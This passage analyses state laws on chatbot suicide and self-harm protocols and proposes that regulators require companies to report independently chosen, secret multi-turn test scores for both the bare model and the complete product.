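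The laws also let a company present training as part of its protocol. California requires operators to publish details of their protocols, and Anthropic's public account of how it handles suicide and self-harm, which resembles the statute's wording, describes methods to "train, detect, and respond". But a company gains little legally from training well, because neither law requires evidence about the quality of replies. Lawsuits add some pressure to train well, since families have sued over what chatbots wrote as well as over missing interventions, but a lawsuit comes after someone has been hurt.

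A state that wanted to reward good replies could require companies to report scores for both the bare model and the complete product on the same multi-turn conversations, as Anthropic already does. Regulators could then see when a model was getting worse, even if a good system prompt kept the product's score high. An independent body would need to choose the conversations and keep them secret, because a developer that wrote its own test could raise both scores by making the test easier.
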